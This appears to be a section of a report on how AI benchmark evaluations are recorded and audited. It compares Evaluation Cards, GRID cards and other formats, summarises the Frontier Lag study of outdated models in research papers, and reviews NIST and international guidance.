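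Several groups have proposed standard records for evaluations. BenchmarkCards (Anna Sokol and colleagues, 2025) describe a benchmark's objectives, methods, intended uses and limitations. Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database for the results of individual runs, with tools that convert the output of common evaluation packages. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines both with information about the models. Li, Fan and Zhuang's GRID card covers one model on one benchmark.

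| Format | Records settings? | Records who ran the test? | Records sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchmarkCards | Only the benchmark's own method | No, because they do not describe runs | At most as a stated limitation |
| Every Eval Ever | Yes | Yes | No, but others can compare its records |
| Evaluation Cards | Yes, where published | Yes | Only where comparable reports already exist |
| GRID card | Yes | Not a listed field | Yes, for scores, pass marks and rankings |

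Evaluation Cards replace a bare benchmark name with a path of up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" is traced to its accuracy on one part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Each record also carries four signals. Reproducibility shows whether basic settings such as temperature and output limit are missing, and completeness gives the share of 28 documentation fields that are filled in. Provenance shows whether the developer or an outside group reported the score. Comparability flags scores that differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters, and lists the settings that differ.

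Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and temperature was missing for 93.9%. Both the developer and an outside group reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outside groups' records contained 16.6% of them on average. These figures describe only the collected records, so a setting that a developer published only in a PDF may count as missing.

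Only 1.8% of all pairs had results from more than one party, so the comparability signal is based on little data. How often those parties disagree depends on what is counted. Scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs with results from more than one party, but they differed by that much in 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) where more than one organisation had reported on a metric. The 5% threshold also ignores sampling noise. If two evaluators each draw 200 questions at random for a model that would get 77% of all such questions right, their scores will differ by more than five points almost one time in four.

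A GRID card requires the auditor to run alternative settings themselves. It records the original settings and score, then the lowest, mean and highest scores across a named set of alternatives. It also records how often a pass-or-fail verdict changes and how stable the ranking is. It ends with a list of what the auditor did not vary.

Li, Fan and Zhuang's data show what such a card would contain for Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA. Across 48 combinations of prompt, randomness, worked examples and scoring method, the model scores between 37.3% and 69.5%, with a mean of 51.9%. If a buyer requires 50%, the model passes under 24 combinations and fails under the other 24. The card would report this as the share of all pairs of combinations that disagree, which is 24 × 24 out of 1,128, or 51%. Across the combinations, the three models in the experiment rank in five of their six possible orders. The list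 of things held constant would include the set of 295 questions and the models' 4-bit compression.

The models were small (seven to nine billion parameters), so the ranges may not apply to current leading models. The GRID card is only a research proposal, with no rules for enforcing it.

### One model tested, all of "AI" described

An audit can report its settings well and still draw a conclusion about the wrong set of models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, May 2026, revised September 2026) measures how far the models tested in academic papers fall behind the best ones available. It gives the example of an imaginary paper that tests GPT-4o mini without tools or web search and concludes in its abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis".

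A search of a research database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 found 112,303 candidates. A language model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on an applied task, such as one in medicine, law or coding. For each paper, the gap is the Epoch Capabilities Index of the best model available at the time of the test, minus that of the best model the paper tested. A paper that tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was the best available has a gap of 12.63 points.

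The median gap was 10.45 points across 12,668 papers with usable scores, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was zero in 17.2% of the papers. It grew by an estimated 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). Over the same period, the best available models gained about 12.5 points a year, so the models in papers also improved, but more slowly.

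The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, but only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give that date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication.

| How they dated the tests | Median gap |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
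| Only the 746 papers with a stated date and usable scores | 3.52 |

The last row involves no guessing, but it uses only papers that state a date, and these are not typical. Only 28% of papers in medicine and 5% in coding state one. Every estimate is positive, so the evidence supports the direction of the gap much better than its headline size. This result is "same direction, different size", one of the four possible outcomes of a sensitivity test.

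Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far a tested model trailed a better one from the same family released within 90 days of it. The median gap was 12.63 points. More than half of these comparisons paired GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose listed release dates are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is one day earlier. Using that date puts the pair outside the 90-day limit and reduces the median to 8.54 points.

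The language model labelled whether each abstract drew a conclusion about the tested model or about AI in general. Correcting these labels with 231 abstracts that two people had coded gave an estimate that 52.5% of abstracts generalised to AI (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). Using only one person's labels would give 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the person. The odds that an abstract generalised to AI rose by about 23% a year.

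Papers reported model settings poorly. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether it was on. The full-text figure is the fairer test because abstracts are short. Only 36 of 3,052 full texts (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to the model.

Gringras and Salahshoor then counted papers with problems in all three areas: a gap of at least 12 points, weak or undisclosed settings, and poor support for a general claim. They counted a paper as having the third problem only if it both drew a conclusion about AI in general and made no comparison with people. In fields where such a comparison would be expected, 8.9% of papers had all three problems. When either fault was enough for the third problem, the share was 36.8%, about four times as high.

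As Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge, none of this shows that any paper's conclusion is wrong, because they did not repeat the papers' tests on better models. They also disclose that they planned a full specification curve but did not report one, so readers can see how several choices affect the results individually, but not in combination.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test existing models. The core items are the exact model version, the level of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these takes about 500 characters, or two sentences. They want journals to require the core items, reviewers to check that the settings support the conclusion, and funders to pay for access to better models. The core items would make an overbroad claim easier to spot. But they do not require authors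 to test whether the conclusion holds under a different setting, so an auditor would still need something like a GRID card.

### Official guidance

US government guidance in this area is new and voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, released a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and invited comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists the aims as validity, transparency and reproducibility, and describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

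In a companion publication, AI 800-3, NIST recommends explicit statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is and separate the sources of variation in scores. It illustrates the approach with 22 AI models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, and finds that the approach often measures uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Auditors could use such estimates in the uncertainty column of a result map, but a more precise estimate of accuracy doesn't help a reader decide whether accuracy was the right metric.

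In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes published a best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) that excludes the interpretation of results, adversarial tests of safeguards and evaluations of agents from its scope. It notes that many of its practices also apply to agents, and refers readers to AI 800-2 and a METR protocol for the additional problems agents raise. An audit of agent-safety benchmarks is mostly about interpretation and agents, so the auditor cannot rely on this document alone.

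### Cost, selection and the reader who wants one number

The main practical objection to fuller reporting is the work involved. Reuel and colleagues point out that forms evaluators must fill in by hand have not been widely adopted. Their system therefore extracts what it can from existing records, and an incomplete card is still usable. This reduces the work, but the system cannot extract settings that nobody published.

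Running alternatives takes more time and compute than describing them. Li, Fan and Zhuang needed 1,764 runs for three small models on five benchmarks, and the same design would take far more compute for agents that work for hours. An auditor with a small budget can re-score stored answers, rerun the one or two choices most likely to matter, and list the rest as untested so that readers don't assume the results are stable under those choices.

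More seriously, an auditor can choose alternatives that make a result look stable. On TruthfulQA, the three models in Li, Fan and Zhuang's study keep the same order under all 12 combinations that score answers by probability. Including written answers brings the total to 48 combinations, and 47.9% of these contradict the majority verdict for one pair of models. A developer could truthfully report only the first set and claim a perfectly stable ranking. That choice would be defensible, because the two scoring methods measure somewhat different things.

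Li, Fan and Zhuang acknowledge that disclosure alone can't prevent this. They suggest that for official use, somebody other than the party making the claim should control the card. Publishing the stored answers also helps, because critics can then apply scoring rules that the auditor left out. The auditor should at least explain why it left them out.

Some readers don't have time for these details. The policy staff whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways, so Evaluation Cards open in a plain-language view. This view displays sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented" instead of a list of missing fields.

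A single number is reasonable if the alternatives agree. The auditor can give the result on the primary measure, followed by the range. If the alternatives disagree, as they do for Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, the buyer needs to know that the verdict depends on the test settings and needs the score under the settings closest to the planned use.
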